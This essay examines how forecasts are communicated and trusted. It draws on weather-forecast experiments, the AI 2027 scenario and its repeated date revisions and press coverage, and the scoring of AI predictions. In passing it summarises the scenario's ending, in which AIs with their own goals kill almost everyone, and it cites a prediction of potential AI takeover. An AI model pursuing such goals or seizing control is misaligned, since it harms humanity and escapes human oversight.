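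In a second study with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained to some of them how the recommendation followed from the cost and the probability. The explanation somewhat reduced the effect of false alarms, but students did not follow the recommendations significantly more often. This suggests that explaining why a failed warning was reasonable may do little to repair trust. Showing the probability in each round helped more than explaining the method once.

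### Forecasts that change

Weather forecasters sometimes stand by a public forecast despite new information because they fear that changing it will make them look incompetent. In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State on a Wednesday that destructive winds would arrive on Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they did not immediately tone down the warning. Saturday was merely windy, and people across the country criticised the forecast.

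In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) describe this episode and three experiments on the choice it illustrates. Students advised schools on whether to close for snow after seeing a forecast made two days ahead and a second made one day ahead. Some forecasts changed between the two days. Independently of this, half of the main test forecasts were exactly right and half were wrong by two inches, enough to make closing or staying open a mistake.

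Changed forecasts reduced trust by 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 standard deviations in the three experiments, while wrong forecasts reduced it by 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79. The gap was smallest in the third experiment, which is the fairest comparison because it was the only one in which every change was as large as every error and big enough to alter the decision about closing. Students trusted forecasts that changed and proved right more than forecasts that stayed the same and proved wrong, but in the third experiment this difference was not statistically significant.

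The students handled changed forecasts sensibly. Their own snowfall estimates depended far more on the newer forecast than on the older one. They were also more cautious after a change. When the second forecast was four inches, below the six-inch threshold for closing schools, students in the second experiment closed 23% of schools if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. With one exception, their trust did not keep falling over a run of changed forecasts from the same source, though each run was only six forecasts long.

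Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, later showed 398 participants real forecasts from historical records, in which the changes from one forecast to the next varied in size. These changes slightly increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it. Errors still reduced trust, but less when the forecast included a probability.

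*The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) offers two explanations for the surprising result. People may treat a change as an honest sign of uncertainty, or the result may be due to the particular storms used. Most of the changes were increases, and in nearly three quarters of those cases even more snow fell than the revised forecast predicted. The changes may therefore have gained trust because they brought the forecasts closer to the actual snowfall.

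If the second explanation is correct, the effect of revising an AGI forecast will depend on what happens next. AI 2027 has revised its dates, and someone who hears in 2026 that a forecast has moved from 2027 to 2030 will have to wait years to learn whether the change was an improvement. Meanwhile, an opponent can call the change an excuse. Still, none of these experiments suggests that forecasters would gain by defending a date they no longer believe. At worst, they lose some trust by revising, and they are likely to lose more by refusing to revise once the date passes.

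### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Some experts avoid mentioning uncertainty because they worry it will make them look ignorant. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that the wording makes a large difference. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw either a numerical range or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

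The vague statement reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The numerical range had no significant effect on either. In a second experiment, the vague statement again reduced trust in the number but not in the source.

Those experiments dealt with present facts, and people may expect experts to be less certain about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested estimates of both. They first gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. They then gave 2,309 people in Britain estimates of either current or future deaths. In both studies, numerical ranges did little or no harm to trust, while statements that mentioned uncertainty without quantifying it could lower trust in both the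 figure and its source. But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

These findings complicate Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. The statement is true, but this kind of unquantified uncertainty reduces trust in experts. Adding a range of dates might help, but a range for AGI can span decades, and *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a research review, notes that people may respond better to a narrow range than a wide one. The review also describes a Canadian experiment about an invented germ in tap water, about which scientists had no consensus. Trust in the government was marginally higher when it called the germ a potential risk and recommended precautions. A government could describe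 AGI the same way without choosing between the experts.

Most of this research measures trust immediately after people read a statement, but the benefit of admitting uncertainty may come later, when the forecast fails. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* summarises three earlier lines of research. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and less to blame. Investors had less trust in financial forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and turned out to be wrong. But in research on geological forecasts, admitting uncertainty made no detectable difference to credibility after an unlikely event occurred.

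### What carries over to AGI forecasts

The case for stating a probability when announcing that AGI may be near is fairly strong. Stated probabilities improved decisions in both cost-loss games and limited the damage from false alarms in Bolton and Katok's game. However, players always saw the probability, whereas a headline about AGI may leave it out, as the title of Christiano's podcast interview did.

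Players also saw the result of each salting decision within moments, and after 60 nights a student had some idea of how often a 30% forecast came true. People who hear AGI forecasts get no such practice. Suppose a forecaster gives a one-in-three chance of AGI within a year, three years in a row, and each forecast is sound. There is still a 30% chance that all three years will pass without AGI. Many listeners would probably take that as strong evidence that the forecaster was wrong, even though it is weak evidence.

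The probabilities in most of these games were also well founded, which may be essential. In one of their 2020 experiments, Burgeno and Joslyn gave some students probabilities between 30% and 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time whatever the forecast said. Those probabilities did not increase trust. Nobody knows whether AGI probabilities are better founded, because they rest on personal judgement and on models that nobody has been able to test against AGI's arrival. The experiments therefore give less support to stating a precise 33% chance of AGI than to stating odds for earlier events that people can check.

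Burgeno and Joslyn also distinguish trust based on a forecaster's past performance from trust based on the forecaster's intentions. They measured only the first, so their results do not show whether a stated probability would reassure people who suspect that a company head's forecast is a sales pitch.

Finally, the experimenters told players exactly what protection cost and what they stood to lose, so a player could work out what to do from the probability alone. Governments have no agreed figures like these for AGI, so two officials could accept the same probabilities and still recommend opposite policies.

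## How the AI 2027 forecast was published, read and revised

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published probabilities alongside their AI 2027 scenario, but many people remember only the year in its title. The team has since publicly explained almost every change to its forecasts, which makes AI 2027 the best-documented case of a forecast with a wide range of dates becoming known by a single one.

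### The scenario and its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, led the project and worked on it full time with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

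In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating its programming early in 2027, and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's AIs then take over its research and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the two countries keep racing, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and switches to a safer design. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem too certain.

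Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year. Moving the story to a later year would also have meant rewriting much of it, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admitted that the date "would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reproduces a footnote from the scenario's front page in which the team made a similar point.

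Kokotajlo's first choice of title was "What 2027 Looks Like", echoing his 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like". He now thinks his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which had no year in it, would have been better than "AI 2027".

### How the most likely year can mislead

An invented example shows how the mode can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving:

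| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 11% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 5% each year | rises to 100% |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The median is the end of 2029, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. A headline writer who wants a single year will report 2027, although the forecaster sees a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

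The median also moves later as time passes, even if the forecaster learns nothing except that AGI has not arrived. At the end of 2027, the chances for the remaining years add up to 75%. The new median is the point where the total from 2028 onwards reaches half of that, 37.5%, which happens in the middle of 2032. The forecaster has only ruled out the years that have passed, but anyone who compares the old headline year with the new median will think the forecaster has moved the prediction about five years later.

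A detailed story also tends to place events too early. One participant in a forum discussion compared it to a project that takes four months if every step goes as expected, but six with delays. A writer who describes the project step by step will give the four-month timeline.

Lifland also pointed out that a scenario made entirely of likely steps can be much less eventful than the real future. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, even though it has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years.

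### Later dates and the headlines of January 2026

Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He moved it to 2028 that February, to the end of 2029 by August and to about 2030 by November. Lifland's median went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. Critics, including titotal, had found mistakes in the timelines model that accompanied the scenario, and correcting them was one reason for Lifland's change.

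In January 2026 several news outlets reported these revisions as a large retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a *Guardian* story, opened by saying that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and their forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

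The team replied that the coverage had made three kinds of error:

- Some journalists implied that the team had been confident AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.
- Some compared the team's old mode with a median or similar figure from its new forecasts.
- Some attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The Independent was among the outlets the team corrected, even though it had quoted Kokotajlo as saying, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published."

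The team was partly at fault. It conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its website also showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, with a label that journalists missed. The team later switched the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions. In November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario went online, it had added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

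### Complaints about the title

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims that AGI is near, treated Kokotajlo's later dates as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Marcus argued that the United States had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around a fantasy. He also thought scenarios like AI 2027 were practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic.

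His claim about policy is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's own dismissal of imminent AGI in August 2025, or with the administration's looser chip controls.

Marcus and Kokotajlo also disagreed less than the word "postponed" suggests. When the scenario appeared, Marcus called it conceivable but said that the future would very probably turn out differently. The team also thought a later date more likely than 2027, although it found the scenario far more plausible than Marcus did. Marcus then predicted flatly that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave that prediction about a 72% chance of being right.

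Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the title for a different reason, since he thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone whenever it arrives. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains. He compared people who exchange timelines to people who exchange astrological signs. He had not complained before publication because he expected that complaining would make no difference.

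Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that staying silent might have been a mistake.

Other participants defended the title. One argued that people who believe in short timelines should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them if they are wrong. Another thought the year would matter little, because few people will hold the title against the team if AI has advanced dramatically by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped if it has not. This seems right about the extremes, but if AI has transformed programming by the end of 2027 and AGI is still several years away, the title will give opponents an easy way to dismiss a largely sound warning.

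In a separate discussion, a reader urged the team to rename the scenario so that the public would notice its forecasts had changed. Kokotajlo was reluctant because renaming seemed like a lot of trouble to repeat something the team had said from the start. He preferred to publish more scenarios with different dates. If the team had renamed the scenario to match his 2030 median, it would have had reason to regret that within a year.

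### Earlier dates in 2026

The team's forecasts cover several milestones, and news reports can easily confuse them:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the team means by AGI.

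The table shows Kokotajlo's medians, except in the last row, which gives the whole team's forecast.

| Date of forecast | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | – | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | About 18 months earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | End of 2028 | – |
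| November 2026 | – | Probably during 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward because AI agents had improved at programming faster than they expected. They relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubled steadily every four months, this lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

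*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and expected the part above 1 to double every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

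That answer depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's employees had estimated an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, and starting from 1.2 would delay the date to about May 2029.

The forecasters also interpreted the evidence differently. In August, Kokotajlo thought there was an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's equivalent range was June 2027 to October 2070.

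The largest change followed METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

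All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their individual methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This forecast is about automating research inside AI companies, so someone could accept it and still think that AGI will probably take longer. But the team announced in the update's title that the "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 "after all", and left out the condition about slowing development.

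METR's estimate is quite uncertain. It is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the speed-up in those scores, and reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure is 1.3, at the low end of what METR considered plausible, AI would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its historical level. One of the team's November calculations assumes that AI had already reached 1.2 in May, so there would be little sign of the rapid growth that the new dates depend on.

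Other parts of METR's report support the shorter dates. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

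Ajeya Cotra's 2022 median for transformative AI was about 2040. She now works at METR but did not work on the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company defines this roughly as progress that is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

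### Publishing a date or a range

Toby Ord proposed no longer summarising forecasts with a single year, to avoid misunderstandings like those of January 2026. In *Broad Timelines* he divided Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by American presidential term. The forecast gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be ignoring almost two-thirds of the probability. Ord's own forecast, for AI able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, was even broader. His median was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three to a hundred years away.

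Readers of the essay liked the argument but doubted that most people could use a distribution. One suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities publish the range of admitted students' test scores. Another thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people they knew.

Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out such AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That was a fair summary in March 2026. By November, Kokotajlo's team gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so Ord's summary badly understated what some of those forecasters believed. A range is more accurate than a single year, but forecasters still have to update it.

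A date helps because people remember it and can imagine living through it. Lifland thought a scenario felt "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Nearly a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and the response was far larger than he had expected. He believes many readers rightly came to see that AGI could arrive quickly, although some fixed on the year 2027. The team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and he was disappointed that so few people wrote good ones.

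Nobody can tell how much of that attention was due to the year, because the scenario also had a well-known blogger's prose, an elaborate website and an author who had resigned from OpenAI, and the team did not test the same text under another title. Lifland's account of what readers learned is only his impression. AI 2027 shows that a footnote and a published set of probabilities may not be enough to stop journalists from reporting the most likely year as a firm prediction.

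Another argument for emphasising early dates does not depend on publicity. One reader of Ord's essay expected work designed for a short timeline to remain fairly useful if AGI comes later, and thought that work designed for a long timeline tends to carry over less well if AGI comes soon. But surprising forecasts spread easily whether or not they deserve extra weight, so, as someone pointed out in another discussion, the attention that short timelines receive is unlikely to match what good planning would require.

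### What would count as failure in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, asks people who worry about AI to reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 arrives and the situation still feels much as it did in 2025. The post accepts that AI poses a real problem, but argues that their community has spent two decades trying to frighten people into action. It argues that alarm is useful when a house is burning but exhausts people when the house is sinking over decades.

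The post also raises a problem with testing AI 2027. If the prediction fails, its supporters can say it failed because the warning worked. The November forecast has a similar problem, since it applies only if companies do not deliberately slow down, and the forecasters are urging them to slow down. If they do, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody would know whether the forecast had been sound.

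One reader objected that 2028 was the wrong year for a test, because most people with fairly short timelines thought AGI would most likely arrive between about 2032 and 2037. Another replied that the public had heard much more about AI 2027 than about those later forecasts. People who became worried because of the most widely shared predictions would have good reason to reconsider if those predictions failed, even if most specialists had never believed them.

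Someone also asked whether Kokotajlo's team had believed its date or had chosen one close enough to scare people. Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short," and said he now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. His earlier forecasts support this, since 2027 had been his published median for more than two years before the scenario came out.

In 2025 the AI 2027 team thought the milestones in its story would probably arrive later than 2027, but it now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive that year. If companies press ahead and none has appeared by January 2028, critics will be able to cite the team's forecast as well as the title. But it may be hard to establish whether the milestone has been reached, because it depends on which researchers a company would choose to keep, and the company may not tell anyone.

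## Scored AI predictions and the case for giving dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues could have avoided most of this trouble by not naming a year in AI 2027, but they chose to be concrete because they found claims about the future "frustratingly vague". A dated prediction lets others check whether the forecaster was right, but opponents may still quote a bad miss decades later.

### What dates are good for

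Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of always saying that AGI is just ahead. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* compared the heads of AI companies to Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. Anyone who wrote down Musk's predictions could show that the date kept moving back. A written record can also show that the accusation is false. Someone who said "ten years" in 2020 and says "four years" in 2026 has predicted 2030 both times.

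Precise forecasts also help forecasters find their mistakes. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast depended on separate estimates of how much companies would spend on training, how cheap computing power would become and how fast algorithms would improve. In a later review, discussed in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and prices, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had estimated. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. Nobody could have found this error if she had said only that AI was some way off.

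Forecasts for the near future can be checked and corrected sooner. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By March METR's estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, though this was very uncertain, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

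It is harder to tell from scores which experts to trust. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, domain experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) easily beat educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was small and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so the results are weak evidence about who can foresee a sudden change.

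### How the Brier score works

The most common way to score a forecast is the Brier score. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the probability the forecaster gave. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters give AGI a 90% and a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date:

| | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 40% |
|---|---|---|
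| AGI does not arrive | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| AGI arrives | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.6² = 0.36 |

Forecasters get the best score on average by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% and says so expects a score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Announcing 90% to attract attention would worsen the expected score to 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49.

If AGI does not arrive, the 90% forecast looks bad, because the forecaster gave that outcome only a one-in-ten chance. One outcome hardly tests a 40% forecast, because the forecaster should not be very surprised either way. If 40% is exactly right and a rival says 60%, the rival still has a 40% chance of getting the better score on a single event. Over 25 independent events of the same kind, that chance falls to about 15%.

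AGI can arrive only once, so forecasters have to build their track records by predicting other events. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to predict intermediate steps too. Even a long list of such predictions may contain less information than it seems to, because someone who underestimates the pace of AI will probably miss on many benchmarks at once, and 25 of those misses may all come from that one mistake.

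### The costs of a miss

Audiences may not weigh hits and misses equally, as the Brier score does. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* lists earlier failed predictions by well-known people among its reasons for doubting current ones. Some opponents dismiss predictions before their dates arrive, as David Sacks did in August 2025.

One writer who worries about AI risk pointed out that the safety movement is a broad coalition, so some of its members are bound to make wrong predictions. A cautious researcher who never named a year may then be blamed for a campaigner's missed date. The writer recommended making fewer and less specific forecasts, and putting more effort into plans that would work if AGI came soon.

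Not giving dates would give opponents less to quote, but it would also make the movement's claims harder to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects superintelligence, and he has admitted that people have every right to be suspicious when those predicting a disaster can postpone it forever. Sceptics who say that AGI is a long way off, without saying how long, are just as hard to prove wrong.

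A person can refuse to give a date for AGI and still predict nearer events. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano publicly disagreed about how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky's higher estimate counts in his favour, but neither had expected the result. Christiano's Brier score was 0.85, and Yudkowsky's was at most 0.71.

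Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even this clear result showed little about how fast AI was improving. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

### Two famous misses

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to.

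Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, counts the prediction as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice was clearly bad, since there is now a shortage of radiologists. But his prediction was about how well AI would do the work, and the number of radiologists is a poor measure of that.

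### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes a great deal to "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It told a story for each year from 2022 to 2026. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions about the first three years and graded them:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
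|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The reader graded the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland. Even if the grading was somewhat generous, this is a good record for a story that Kokotajlo had not expected to come true in every detail.

Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen that companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering. He had also predicted that AI assistants would take off in 2026. He thought he had been lucky to get some of the years exactly right.

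Kokotajlo wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to become so effective that liberals and conservatives would use separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this too, though he thought the effect of propaganda was very hard to measure. His forecasts of AI's capabilities were good, and if anything too modest, but his most prominent forecast of the harm it would do was much less successful.

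### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of events with that of their scenario. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure events moved roughly a third as fast as in the scenario. Across all the quantitative measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

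The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including one that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. The February estimate had also depended on the method, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%. Progress on METR's time horizon was slightly ahead of the team's model but only 66% as fast as on the team's published graph, which contained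 an error.

The team was grading itself, so outside assessments are useful. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that by the end of September 2025 events were about a month behind the scenario. The scenario had covered only six months by then, so a month's delay means events were moving at about 83% of the predicted pace.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a much harsher conclusion by examining how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The scenario implied that models could complete tasks more than 110 times as long as those the companies reported, at the same 80% success rate. A large gap is plausible because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two.

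The most important measure for the scenario's main claim is how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup was behind schedule in February, but in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that it was five months ahead. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but anyone who had stopped grading in February would have had the opposite impression.

### Who underestimated progress

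Most forecasters expected slower progress than AI 2027 did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, and the general public had too. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company heads had been too optimistic. Todd thought a listener would have done pretty well by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

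The largest errors were in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, a forecast that would receive a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution is correct. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

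Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that critics of that view were wrong. But he published his own errors, including a revenue forecast that may prove too high. He also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and still be right about its effects on the economy.

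Other comparisons found errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but according to Lifland and Kokotajlo it was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

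### Whether safety advocates have already cried wolf

These scores mostly cover predictions about what AI can do, but safety advocates are often accused of raising false alarms about catastrophe. At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that the advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

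Soon afterwards the writer who had recommended fewer forecasts looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that events had disproved. The writer first checked several articles and posts that accused advocates of false alarms, and none cited one. The best-known warnings of 2023, including an open letter calling for a six-month pause, had given no date for disaster. One accuser had named Hinton, but he predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would emerge in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043.

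The writer then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that qualified. One reply pointed to The Future Society, a nonprofit that in 2023 had proposed strict rules for models above a certain amount of computing power, although Meta had already released a model above it. Someone also said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that every model above the same threshold risked causing extinction, but the writer could not verify this. The writer called The Future Society's threshold a mistake, but argued that asking for precautions is different from predicting a disaster without them.

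As the writer acknowledged, the search was far from thorough. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably sympathised with the advocates. The standard was also so strict that anyone who warned vaguely of doom "soon" could never fail it. The search suggests that few prominent advocates had given a date for catastrophe, but it doesn't show that their warnings were sound. The public may not apply such a strict standard. Someone who remembers frightening headlines from 2023 may feel misled even if nobody quoted in them named a year.

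The writer did accept a deadline for the movement as a whole. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged by about 2035, the writer thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

Christiano has since come much closer to giving a date for a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, summarises him as predicting "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". Scoring puts such a forecaster at a disadvantage. If Christiano gives a 10% chance of takeover and the year passes safely, his Brier score is 0.01, slightly worse than the perfect 0 of a sceptic who called it impossible. The sceptic would score 1 if a takeover happened, but possibly no one would survive to record it.

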